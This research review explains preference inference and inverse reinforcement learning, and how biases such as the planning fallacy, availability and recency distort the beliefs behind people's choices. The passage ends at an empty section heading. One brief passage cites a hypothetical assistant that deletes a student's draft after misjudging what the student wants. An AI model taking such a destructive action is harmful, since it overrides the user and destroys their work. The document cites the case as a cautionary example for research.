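# Availability, recency and misplaced confidence in models that infer human preferences from behaviour

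## Why do a person's beliefs matter when we infer what they want?

Preference inference is the task of estimating what a person wants from the choices they make. Economists do this when they infer a shopper's tastes ("revealed preferences") from purchases, and recommender systems do much the same with clicks. When the choices are steps in a longer task, such as driving across a city or writing a paper, the problem is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), defined it as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". A reward function assigns each situation or action a number for how much the person wants it. Developers of language models use a one-step version, in which people compare two answers and a program fits a reward function to their judgments.

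The word "optimal" in that definition reflects a strong assumption. People choose based on what they believe, so someone with a false belief can choose a bad way to get something they care about a great deal. An observer who overlooks the false belief will then misjudge what the person wants.

### The late paper

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The obvious explanation is that the student wanted to finish on time but underestimated the work. A method that assumes the student knew how long the work would take must instead infer that the student likes losing sleep to chase a deadline and then missing it.

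This error is common, and psychologists call it the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo, all in the last semester of an honours thesis, when they would hand it in. The students' best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but the theses took an average of 55.5 days, excluding four students who still had not finished two semesters later. Just under 30% finished by the date they had predicted. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted for the case where everything went as badly as it could. The sample was small, but the same researchers found similar optimism about other academic and everyday tasks.

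The errors ran mostly in one direction, so an observer who knows about them can correct for them when inferring preferences. The guesses also correlated at 0.77 with the actual times, which means that students who expected to take longer generally did. Even a badly biased belief can therefore follow actual outcomes closely enough to guide what a person does.

Correcting for the wrong error, however, can be as bad as correcting for none. Suppose the observer explains the late paper by hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to rewards in the near future. The student then seems to enjoy the long nights of writing for their own sake. Shah and colleagues point out that an assistant built on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

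### States, actions and planners

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process, which has states (for the student, how many pages exist and how many days remain), actions (write today, or do something else) and transition probabilities (the chances of each next state after a given action in a given state). A day of writing might add three pages with probability 0.5 and end in a discarded draft otherwise. The reward function assigns numbers to states and actions, perhaps a large positive one for handing the paper in on time and a small negative one for a night without sleep.

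A demonstrator is the real or simulated person whose behaviour we observe. A planner is the procedure that turns the demonstrator's reward function and beliefs about the world into a policy, which gives the action (or the chance of each action) in every state. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from the policy, or from a sample of its actions. It assumes some planner and looks for the reward function that would have produced the behaviour.

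For an optimal planner, the value of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward, $T$ holds the transition probabilities and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best that can follow, averaged over the states it might lead to.

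A person's beliefs enter the equation through $T$, and the equation describes someone who knows the true transition probabilities. The student planned with a $T$ in which pages accumulate faster than they really do, and so valued the same actions differently from someone who wanted the same things but knew the true $T$. An observer who computes $Q$ from the true $T$ is working out what a better-informed student would have done.

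### Boltzmann rationality

Even a well-informed person doesn't pick the best option every time, so most methods soften the assumption of optimality. The standard way is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action grows with the exponential of its value:

$$P(a) \propto \exp(\beta \times \text{value of } a)$$

If two options are worth 3 and 2 and the constant $\beta$ is 1, the exponentials are about 20.1 and 7.4, so the person picks the better option with probability 20.1/27.5, or 73%. This rises to 95% at $\beta = 3$ and drops to 55% at $\beta = 0.2$. At $\beta = 0$ the person is equally likely to pick either option, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the probability of picking the better one approaches 100%. Only the difference in value matters, so options worth 103 and 102 give the same percentages.

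*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces several justifications for the formula. It satisfies Luce's choice axiom, under which adding a third option leaves the relative odds of the first two unchanged. It also has the maximum entropy (roughly, it adds the least further information) among the distributions that match certain facts about the observed behaviour. Convenience surely contributes to its popularity too. The formula is now the usual link between human ratings and the reward functions used to train language models. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of these models typically treat $\beta$ as a fixed constant, as if every rater were equally reliable on every comparison.

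The parameter $\beta$ describes how reliably a person picks the option that looks best to them. It is easy to confuse with the person's confidence, which is separate. Whether an option looks best for good reasons depends on the person's beliefs, so someone with a very high $\beta$ can consistently act on a mistake.

### From choices to a distribution over reward functions

Few sets of choices point to a single reward function. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show a process with only four states in which at least three quite different reward functions would explain the same behaviour. They therefore compute a probability for every candidate, using Bayes' rule:

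$$P(R \mid \text{choices}) \propto P(\text{choices} \mid R)\, P(R)$$

The last term is the prior, the probability of reward function $R$ before we observe any behaviour. The term before it is the likelihood, which comes from the assumed planner. For each candidate $R$, we calculate the value of every action and use the Boltzmann formula to get the probability of what the person did. Ramachandran and Amir assume a policy that stays the same over time, so the likelihood of a series of choices is the product of the likelihoods of the individual choices. Rescaling the results to sum to one gives the posterior, a distribution over what the person might want.

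A worked example with invented numbers shows how much the inference depends on the beliefs used in the likelihood. Early in the month, the student can spend a week writing or take the week off. The week off is worth 1. Meeting the deadline is worth either 10 (it matters a lot) or 2 (it matters little), and the observer initially considers the two equally likely. The paper is actually a big job, so writing this week gives a 60% chance of making the deadline, and taking the week off gives 10%. The student expects only two weeks of work and so believes the chance is 90% either way. $\beta$ is 1, and the student takes the week off.

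If the observer assumes the student's beliefs are accurate, the calculation depends on how much the deadline matters to the student. If it matters a lot, writing is worth 10 × 0.6 = 6 and the week off is worth 10 × 0.1 + 1 = 2, so the student would take the week off less than 2% of the time. If it matters little, both options are worth 1.2 and the student is equally likely to choose either. An observer who sees the student take the week off therefore concludes that the student almost certainly doesn't care about the deadline. But if the observer uses the student's own beliefs, the week off is worth exactly 1 more than writing whether or not the deadline matters, so the observer learns nothing from the choice about whether the student cares.

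| Beliefs the observer assumes | Chance of a week off if the deadline matters a lot | Chance of a week off if it matters little | Probability that it matters a lot, given the week off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (60% and 10%) | 1.8% | 50% | 3.5% |
| The student's own (90% and 90%) | 73% | 73% | 50% |

More data makes the first observer's inference worse. If the student does the same thing with the next paper, the first observer's 3.5% falls to about 0.1%. The second observer stays at 50% until a choice distinguishes between the two wishes, such as a run of sleepless nights in the final week.

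### Random error and systematic error

The Boltzmann formula covers random error. A careless person sometimes picks the worse option, but these slips go in no particular direction, so over many observations the person still chooses the preferred option most often. Systematic error pushes choices in the same direction whenever the same circumstances recur, so averaging over more observations doesn't remove it.

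Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats departures from the person's wishes as random noise will predict very well whether they smoke tomorrow, but will infer that they want to smoke. Good prediction is therefore weak evidence that a method has inferred preferences correctly. In one of their simulated cases, an agent eats at a donut shop on two occasions out of three and at a vegetarian café on the other. Their model, which allows for temptation, gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. A model without temptation infers a preference for donuts and must treat the café visit as noise.

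Lowering $\beta$, which gives the behaviour less weight as evidence, reduces this error but does not remove it. In the late-paper calculation, cutting $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 moves the first observer from 3.5% to about 45%. But the inference still favours the wrong answer at every positive $\beta$, and the reduction weakens all the correct inferences along with the faulty one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes the general criticism that noisy rationality leaves out the systematic ways in which people depart from the optimum. Simulations in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) support this criticism. The simulated people applied the Boltzmann formula to values that a bias had already distorted, and no positive $\beta$ describes such a person. Fitting $\beta$ to their behaviour helped somewhat, but it could not always capture what they did.

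The alternative is to include the person's beliefs in the model, either as an assumption or as another unknown. Evans and colleagues treat them as unknown and infer beliefs, biases and preferences together. When one of their agents takes a roundabout route towards a noodle shop that is closed, the model allows for the possibility that the agent likes noodles and doesn't know about the closure. If the agent does know, the route is no evidence of whether it likes noodles. However, some assumption about how the agent plans has to come from outside the data, because without any restriction on planning, any reward function can fit the behaviour.

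### Four ways to misjudge a probability

Which mistaken beliefs, then, should a method expect? Psychologists have documented a great many, and four of them concern probability directly.

Availability means judging how frequent or probable something is by how easily instances come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, who introduced the idea, noted that ease of recall generally goes along with real frequency but also responds to other things, and that this is where the bias comes from. Recency means giving later items in a sequence more weight than the task warrants; primacy is the same fault with earlier items. Overconfidence, in the sense that matters here, means being surer of a belief than the evidence justifies, and underconfidence means being less sure than it justifies. (Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found researchers using the first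 word for two other things as well, overrating one's own performance and overrating one's standing relative to others.)

The example of the late paper involves a more general kind of mistaken belief, which neither availability nor recency obviously explains. Buehler and colleagues found that people predicting when they will finish a task think mainly about how the plan will unfold and little about how long earlier tasks took. Availability and recency apply when people do consult their memories or a series of evidence, and the result seems to vary with the setting. Schlottmann (2018), in *How Children Form and Update Beliefs from an Evidence Series*, notes that adults tend to show recency when they revise a judgement after every item, but rarely when they give a single judgement at the end.

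A method for inferring preferences needs a rule that it can apply in every state of a task, and an effect that appears only in some settings doesn't readily supply one. Shah and colleagues judged availability and recency too dependent on context to carry over to their navigation task, so they used simulated demonstrators with overconfident or underconfident beliefs instead. Whether that choice is sound depends on two separate questions. The first is how much availability and recency depend on context, and whether that dependence is regular enough to model. The second is whether a planner that simply exaggerates or understates the probability of the most likely outcome can adequately represent a person whose beliefs come from memory.

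## When does ease of recall distort judgements of frequency?

To correct for availability, an observer needs to know when ease of recall and true frequency differ. Usually they agree, and people are good at sensing how easily they can recall things. Before testing for any bias, Tversky and Kahneman gave 28 students seven seconds to guess how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. For other categories, the students listed the members without guessing first. Across 16 categories, the average guess correlated at 0.93 with the average number the students actually named. Researchers disagree about whether people use this sense of ease to judge how common something is, and how often it misleads them when they do.

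### The letter task and the fame lists

Words that begin with K come to mind more easily than words with K as their third letter, but a typical English text contains twice as many of the second kind. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) was more likely to be the first or third letter of a word picked at random from an English text, excluding words of fewer than three letters. Among them, 105 chose the first position for most of the letters and 47 chose the third. The median guess for every letter was that it comes first twice as often as it comes third. In a variant of the task, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

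The researchers had picked letters for which the answer that comes easily is wrong. Using a published count of English words, they found that eight of 20 consonants are more common in third place than in first. They dropped X and Z as rare, dropped D because the pattern held only in three-letter words, and used the other five. This selection is sensible for testing whether ease can override frequency, which requires letters for which the two suggest different answers, but it's a poor way to find out how often people misjudge letters. The other 12 consonants are more common in first place, so someone who assumes that consonants tend to come first will be right about most of them but wrong about all five in the task. Lopes and Oden raised this objection in 1991, and *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased* (Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1998) took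 it as its starting point.

The other well-known experiment in the 1973 paper avoids this problem, because the researchers built the materials themselves. They recorded lists of 39 names, read at a rate of one every two seconds. Two lists had 19 famous women (Elizabeth Taylor, for instance) and 20 less famous men, and two had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Some listeners wrote down the names they could remember, on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 listeners judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Recall and judgement both favoured the famous names, although they were measured in different people. The mistake was small. The numbers of men and women differed by only one, so a slight bias towards the famous names was enough to make most listeners wrong.

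The letter result has held up in a much larger sample. The FORRT replication atlas, a catalogue of repeat studies, lists one replication of Tversky and Kahneman, which Ebersole and colleagues ran in 2016 as part of the Many Labs 3 project. About 2,900 people judged the letters to be more common in first position than in third, with d = 0.50 (the effect size in standard deviations) and a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.54. But repeating the task doesn't answer the objection about the choice of letters, which would require testing a wider set of letters.

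### What happens with a wider set of letters

Sedlmeier and colleagues asked German-speaking students to compare how often each of 13 letters, including vowels, appeared in the first and second positions of words. In their count of German text, C came first in only 10% of the words that had it in either position, while G came first in 99%.

They also measured availability directly, which the 1973 letter experiment had not done. In one test, 131 students had ten seconds at a time to write as many words as they could with a given letter in a given position. In another, the experimenters timed how long 20 students took to think of a single such word. Words with the letter in first position were easier to produce in almost every case. Their median share of the words written ranged from 50% to 75% depending on the letter, and the equivalent figure from the timings ranged from 53% to 79%. Tversky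 and Kahneman were therefore right that words are easier to find by their first letter. Anyone who judged frequency by ease of recall would conclude that nearly every letter is more common in first position, even letters that seldom occur there.

Across three studies with 581 participants, students' judgements of which position a letter was more common in generally followed the true proportions. In the study that gave each of 390 Munich students a single letter, the typical estimate for C, L, N and R was never above 50%. In another study, students spent 90 seconds per task producing words before giving any estimates, which should have encouraged them to rely on recall. Their estimates shifted somewhat but kept the same pattern.

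The estimates did contain a systematic error, though a different one. Students overestimated low proportions and underestimated high ones, roughly according to this rule:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{actual} - 0.7 \times (\text{actual} - 50\%)$$

The 0.7 comes from a 1953 study by Attneave, in which people judged how common each letter of the alphabet is. R begins about 20% of the German words that have it in either position, so the rule gives an estimate of 41%. For a letter at 90%, it gives 62%. The estimates are in the right order, but they differ by only 21 percentage points instead of 70. Many studies of judged frequency find this regression towards the middle.

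The rule is also easier to model than availability, since it covers every letter. Someone with beliefs like these will usually be right about which of two outcomes is more likely, but may go wrong when weighing a probability against a downside. The error resembles underconfidence about the most likely outcome. However, the rule describes the median of a group, and judging letter frequencies is very different from judging the consequences of one's own actions.

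The two sets of results are hard to reconcile fully. Both include the letters L, N and R, and the American students misjudged all three. The studies differ in language and the positions compared, and either difference could matter. The safest reading is that ease of recall can produce a large and repeatable error on selected materials, while people's general knowledge of frequencies remains fairly good. An observer who assumed that everyone judges by recall would try to correct many beliefs that were already roughly right.

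### Number recalled and felt ease

Availability could work through how many instances a person recalls or through how easy recalling them feels. The two usually go together, because people who remember more also find it easier. To separate them, Schwarz and colleagues asked people in a 1991 study to describe either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had been assertive, and then to rate their own assertiveness. Those who described 12 rated themselves as less assertive than those who described 6, even though they had recalled more examples. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that people found it hard to think of 12 examples and took the difficulty as a sign that they weren't very assertive.

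Hundreds of experiments have since compared asking people to recall few examples with asking for many, on topics from health risks to public transport. *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2018) is a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) covering 142 papers, 263 studies and 582 effects. The most relevant subset is the 298 effects for which researchers expected the original result to appear and asked people to judge the same thing they had been recalling. In this subset, the average correlation between being asked for few examples and giving the higher judgement was 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.28).

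Many of these studies also asked people how easy the task had felt, so Weingarten and Hutchinson could check whether felt ease explains the result. They split the effect into an indirect part, which runs through reported ease (0.114), and a direct part, which does not (0.105). Felt ease therefore accounted for about half of the effect, and for less when they allowed for measurement error. One possible explanation for the rest is that people who struggle to find a twelfth example start to think of counterexamples. Another is that ease makes people more confident in the examples they have found, and this confidence affects their judgement.

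Most of this work also concerns attitudes and traits, whereas inferring preferences requires knowing what people believe about frequencies and probabilities. Weingarten and Hutchinson found no consistent difference between attitude measures and other measures, including judgements of likelihood and frequency. This gives mild support for applying the results beyond attitudes and traits. The evidence for an effect of ease of recall was much weaker when people judged something that they had not been recalling. In one such study, participants listed good or bad things about New York and then judged how far away the city felt. After a correction for missing studies, the average effect on judgements of this kind was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

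### How much survives the correction for publication bias?

Journals accept significant results more readily than null results, so an average over published studies tends to exaggerate an effect. Small studies reach significance only when their estimates are large, so published effects often shrink as studies get bigger. Two regression methods, PET and PEESE, use that trend to estimate the effect in a hypothetical study with no sampling error. PET assumes that the bias grows with a study's standard error, while PEESE assumes that it grows with the square of the standard error. A third method, trim-and-fill, adds the studies that seem to be missing from a lopsided plot of results, and here it added 88. Weingarten and Hutchinson followed a standard rule for choosing between PET and PEESE and preferred the PEESE estimate of 0.19.

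Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?*, a blog post that has not been peer reviewed, disputes that figure. The blogger points to seven effects from samples of fewer than ten people. Six came from one dissertation on 198 children, whose results the dataset had split by age and topic. Because the regression gave every effect equal weight, these tiny samples strongly influenced the trend. When the blogger weighted effects by sample size, the PET estimate fell to 0.006 (confidence interval −0.040 to 0.052). In a new collection that took one main test from each published study, a raw average of 0.34 fell to 0.02.

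| Analysis | Average before correction | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Weingarten and Hutchinson, trim-and-fill | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Weingarten and Hutchinson, PEESE | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Weingarten and Hutchinson, PET | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Replication Index, PET weighted by sample size | 0.23 (unweighted) | 0.01 |
| Replication Index, new set of published studies | 0.34 | 0.02 |

(The blogger's figures are transformed correlations, which at this size are almost the same as ordinary ones.)

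Researchers disagree about how much weight the large studies should get. Weingarten and Hutchinson's dataset already included a very large null study by Yeager and Krosnick. Weighting studies almost entirely by size gave them an average of 0.14, which rose to 0.24 when they removed that study. The large studies deserve most of the weight if all the experiments measure one common effect. But if the effect varies between settings, a single large study of assertiveness shouldn't determine the estimate for all of them.

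The evidence on the original assertiveness experiment is clearer. Replication Index describes two large replications, one by Yeager and colleagues (2019) with 1,325 people and one by Groncki and colleagues (2021) with about 660. The first of the original experiments had only 36 participants. Groncki and colleagues registered their plan in advance. Neither team found a significant effect. The reported statistics correspond to correlations of about 0.03 and 0.05, whereas the average in the meta-analysis was 0.25.

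A later reanalysis relies on a different sign of bias, a sudden jump in the histogram of the studies' z-statistics (each study's estimate divided by its standard error). Bartoš and Schimmack (2025) explain in *Z-Curve Plot* that this histogram should be smooth if researchers publish everything, so a jump at the threshold for significance, or at zero, suggests that some results are missing. They simulated 300 studies with a true effect of 0.30 and then discarded about half of the results that were not both positive and significant. The simple average rose to 0.36, and a standard test based on the relation between effect and study size did not detect the bias. A model that allowed for selective publication estimated the effect at 0.31.

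RoBMA's *Zplot Publication-Bias Diagnostics*, an undated guide to a statistics package, applies this approach to the 298 effects from the meta-analysis. The histogram has a sharp jump just above the threshold for marginal significance and a weaker one at zero. The analysis gives extreme evidence of both publication bias and a remaining effect, though it estimates that effect to be well below the original estimate. The guide cautions that selective publication and questionable research practices can produce similar patterns in the data.

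The corrected analyses still conflict on whether the average effect is zero. An average above zero is compatible with the two failed replications if felt ease affects some judgements but not ratings of assertiveness. Replication Index lists a few candidate judgements with stronger results, including how expensive a shop seems and how well people think they remember an event, but these also need preregistered replications. No estimate of the effect of felt ease is currently reliable enough to use in a model of a person's beliefs.

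### Do the media distort beliefs about causes of death?

The most famous evidence for availability outside the laboratory comes from a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, who asked Americans to estimate how many people die each year from each of 41 causes. They concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide and underestimate undramatic ones such as diabetes and asthma. They compared each estimate with a line fitted through all the causes, so a cause counted as overestimated only if people put it higher than other causes of similar frequency. Newspaper coverage seemed to explain the pattern. Homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide, but the newspaper they examined reported it 9.6 times as often.

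Lichtenstein and colleagues never tested statistically whether dramatic and quiet causes differed. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, ran that test on the original American data and on two later datasets from Germany and Switzerland. He ranked the causes by true frequency, media coverage and people's estimates, and compared the ranks. The media overrepresented dramatic causes in all three countries, but people's estimates showed a similar distortion only in the American data.

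Pachur expressed the evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a model with an effect and a model without one. The original data favoured a distortion in people's judgements by about 8 to 1. The German and Swiss data each favoured no effect by nearly 5 to 1, and the three datasets together favoured no effect by about 7 to 1. But when Pachur included eight more datasets that had frequency estimates but no measure of media coverage, the evidence favoured no effect only slightly and was inconclusive. When he used people's ratings of how dramatic each cause is, the combined estimate was slightly above zero. The usual account of media influence is much less secure than textbooks suggest, but a small distortion remains possible.

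The number of deaths from each cause that people could recall among people they knew predicted their estimates better than media coverage did. After allowing for true frequency, the evidence favoured a link with recalled deaths by about 120 to 1, and it counted against a link with media coverage by about 6 to 1. Pachur suggests that people discount instances they know only from the media. The data are correlational, so they can't establish how anyone reached an estimate. If Pachur is right, people judge by the instances they remember but are selective about which ones they use. This selectivity may be sensible, since deaths in people's own circles generally tracked national frequencies more closely than media coverage did.

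Two neighbours who follow the same news could hold different beliefs about a risk because they know different people, and a model that inferred their beliefs from news coverage would miss the difference.

### What makes the effect grow, shrink or reverse?

The wording of a problem can change which shortcut people use. In another of their 1973 studies, Tversky and Kahneman showed people a diagram with six rows, each with five Xs and one O. A path through the diagram takes one symbol from each row. Paths with five Xs and one O make up about 40% of the total and paths with six Xs about 33%, but 54 of 73 people thought the six-X paths were more common. When the researchers described the same problem as a card game, in which six players each draw from a deck that is five-sixths X, 71 of 82 people got the order right. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people who see the diagram tend to trace individual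 paths, and all-X paths are the easiest to trace. People who read the card version are told the proportion outright, so they choose the result that most resembles the deck.

Associations between items and the spacing of repetitions can also bias judgements of frequency, though these judgements still respond to how often items actually occurred. In the same paper, listeners heard word pairs two or three times each. They judged related pairs, such as knife and fork, to have occurred more often than unrelated pairs with the same number of repetitions. They also gave higher estimates for pairs they had heard three times than for pairs they had heard twice. Earlier memory experiments had found that a repeated item seems more frequent when its repetitions are spread through a list.

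Prior knowledge seems to weaken the effect of how easy recall feels. Weingarten and Hutchinson found smaller effects among people with expertise or firm attitudes, who may have less trouble recalling examples or less need to rely on that feeling. Replication Index similarly suggests that people's ratings of their own assertiveness are hard to shift because they already have settled views of themselves.

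The size and even the direction of the effect also depend on whether people treat the difficulty of recall as informative. Some experimenters gave participants another explanation for the difficulty, such as background music or an oddly shaped space to write in, which reduced the effect and could reverse it. Across 156 effects from conditions designed to weaken or reverse the usual result, the average correlation was −0.18, meaning that people who had listed more examples tended to give higher judgements, as they would if they were going by the count. The usual corrections for missing studies barely changed this figure, but here too researchers may have searched for significant results and then claimed to have predicted them.

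Experimental conditions that made people think more carefully reduced the effect of ease of recall, but making the topic more personally important increased it slightly. People who tend to trust their feelings showed larger effects. Recalling facts about oneself was expected to make the feeling of ease more relevant, but in the standard experiments it was associated with smaller effects. Widening the gap between "few" and "many" was expected to strengthen the contrast in ease, but it made little difference.

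Availability thus has some regularities, but most depend on things that choices alone don't reveal. An observer who sees someone avoid a risk would need to know how the person framed the question, which instances they considered relevant, and whether they treated any difficulty recalling those instances as evidence.

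## When do recent events weigh more than earlier ones?

Recency should be easier to model than availability, provided that people respond to the order of events in a regular way. An observer can often see that order, but can rarely tell which memories come to someone's mind.

Someone who follows Bayes' rule will usually reach the same beliefs whatever order the information arrives in, a property that *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) calls informational path independence. A juror who hears one witness support an alibi and another contradict it should reach the same view whichever witness speaks first. The same paper shows how primacy can arise in someone who is unsure which prior to start from. This person begins with several candidate priors, drops some after the first piece of information, and updates only the rest. Later information can't restore the dropped priors, so the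 early information has more influence on the final belief.

### The belief-adjustment model

Hogarth and Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, tried to explain why some experiments find recency and others find primacy. In their belief-adjustment model, a person treats the current belief as an anchor and adjusts it for each new item of evidence:

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\,[s(x_k) - R]$$

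Here $S_k$ is the strength of the belief after $k$ items, from 0 to 1, $s(x_k)$ is the person's rating of item $k$, $R$ is a reference point and $w_k$ is the weight of the adjustment. When people judge whether an item supports or undermines a claim, the rating runs from −1 to 1 and $R$ is 0, so each item adds to the belief or subtracts from it. When people estimate a quantity, $R$ is the previous belief, so each item moves the belief part of the way towards that item's rating.

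The weight of new evidence depends on how strong the belief already is, written $S_{k-1}$. The weight is $\alpha S_{k-1}$ for evidence against the claim and $\beta(1 - S_{k-1})$ for evidence in favour, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure the person's sensitivity to each kind of evidence. A strong belief therefore falls further than a weak one after evidence against the claim, and rises less after evidence in favour. Ibrahim and Shehata call this a contrast or surprise effect in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (1993).

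An example with invented numbers shows how contrast produces recency. Suppose the belief starts at 0.5, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, and the person rates one item +0.6 and another −0.6. If the favourable item comes first, the belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 and then drops to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32. If the unfavourable item comes first, the belief drops to 0.2 and then rises to 0.68. The person ends up doubtful when the unfavourable item comes last and fairly convinced when the favourable one does. But if both items are favourable, say +0.6 and +0.2, the belief ends at 0.84 in either order. The model predicts strong recency for conflicting evidence and no order effect for consistent evidence.

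This arithmetic assumes that people revise the belief after every item. When people give a single judgement at the end, Hogarth and Einhorn suppose that they anchor on the first item and make one adjustment for everything that follows, which gives the first item an outsized share of the result. Complex evidence is hard to combine in one go, so people revise as they go along even if nobody asks them to. In a long series they tire and become less sensitive to new items. (Hogarth and Einhorn counted up to 12 items as short and 17 or more as long.) For conflicting evidence, the predictions are:

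| When people give a judgement | Short series, simple items | Short series, complex items | Long series |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every item | Recency | Recency | A pull towards primacy |
| Once, at the end | Primacy | Recency | A pull towards primacy |

### How well do the predictions hold?

The contrast effect has good support. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports significant recency when the items conflicted, and stronger recency when their values were further apart, both as the model predicts. The recency persisted even after the experimenters trained people to understand the task. More recently, Schreiner and colleagues found that people judging a sequence of evidence often put disproportionate weight on the latest outcome. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites this result in support of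 its own experiment on how people learn whether to trust an AI system.

Results are less consistent in experiments on cause and effect. In a typical design, a cause seems to produce an effect during the first half of the trials and prevent it during the second, so the two halves cancel out. *Primacy in causal strength judgments* lists one earlier study that found primacy, one that found recency and one that found neither. Rottman and Zhang (2025), in *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, cite several more on each side and note that the effects have usually been subtle, so people probably don't ignore either half entirely.

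Some of the disagreement can be explained. Rottman and Zhang report that people show more recency when they do a second mental task at the same time, and that people with better working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) show slightly more primacy. The wording of the question also matters. In a study by Matute and colleagues, people who judged the strength of a cause roughly averaged all the trials, but people who predicted the next effect relied more on the recent ones. The prediction result is more relevant to preference inference, because choosing an action requires predicting what will happen next.

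Nearly all these experiments lasted minutes, whereas people usually learn about a medicine or a new colleague over weeks. Rottman and Zhang therefore sent some people 24 learning events by smartphone, spread over days, and compared them with others who saw the events in quick succession. They found that people can notice when a cause grows stronger or weaker. A person who keeps only a running estimate couldn't do this, because they would have no earlier estimate to compare it with.

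The model also takes the person's rating of each item as given, but that rating can depend on who supplies the evidence. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) asked 723 people to judge whether five hidden sticks were longer or shorter than five inches on average. A contestant with a known interest in one answer revealed a single stick. Of the 723, 485 expected the contestant to show their most persuasive stick. When these people saw a stick that only weakly favoured the contestant's side, they moved against that side, to an average of 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The other 238 averaged 50.1, almost exactly neutral. In the adding form of the model, favourable evidence always raises a belief, so the model can fit this result only if people had already rated the weak stick as unfavourable, and it doesn't explain when they would.

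It is also hard to know in advance which row of the table applies. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* describes a task in which people inflate a simulated balloon that might burst. Early luck had a lasting effect on how much risk they took, but recent outcomes weakened it. The paper considers whether the belief-adjustment model explains this pattern, and suggests that participants may have revised their beliefs after each pump, revised them only after a whole series of pumps, or switched between the two. If researchers can tell which of these happened only after seeing the results, the model can fit almost any mixture of primacy and recency.

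### Learning a probability from outcomes

In everyday life the evidence is often a string of outcomes, such as whether the bus came on time, and nobody asks for a judgement. The usual model for this case is an error-correction rule:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + a\,(\text{outcome} - \text{old estimate})$$

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and $a$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. This rule is the averaging form of Hogarth and Einhorn's equation with a constant weight. It is popular in psychology and in reinforcement learning (programs that learn from rewards) partly because the person needs to remember only one number.

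To see how the rule treats the past, rewrite it as $(1-a)$ times the old estimate plus $a$ times the outcome. The old estimate was itself $(1-a)$ times an older one plus $a$ times the previous outcome. Substituting repeatedly shows that an outcome from $k$ steps before the latest has the weight

$$a(1-a)^k$$

With $a = 0.3$, the latest outcome has a weight of 0.30, the one before it 0.21, and the one before that 0.147. The last five outcomes together have 83% of the weight, however long the person has been learning.

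Now take an event with a true chance of 0.10 on each occasion, and a person who starts with the correct belief:

| Moment | Believed chance of the event | Believed chance of no event |
|---|---|---|
| Before the event | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Just after the event | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| After one non-event | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| After two | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| After three | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| After four | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| After ten | 0.01 | 0.99 |

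The belief almost quadruples when the event happens and falls below the true chance after four non-events. In the long run it averages exactly 0.10, but it is below 0.10 a little under two-thirds of the time. Recency therefore makes people overweight a rare event just after it occurs and underweight it most of the time. As the last column shows, the person is usually too sure of the most likely outcome, that nothing will happen, but isn't sure enough for a short while after each event. A model that gives this person a fixed degree of overconfidence would be roughly right on most days, but on the days after an event it would treat them as overconfident when they are underconfident.

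People can also end up with weights of this shape if they use Bayes' rule but give too little weight to what they already believed. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* models this in a task where people see a sequence of eight coloured beads and work out which of two boxes they came from. If a person multiplies the log odds of the prior belief by a number below 1 at every step, earlier beads lose influence each time a new one appears. With a multiplier of 0.8, the first bead has about a fifth of the influence of the last. Giving too much or too little weight to the new bead produces no order effect as long as the prior keeps its full weight.

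### Choices learned from experience

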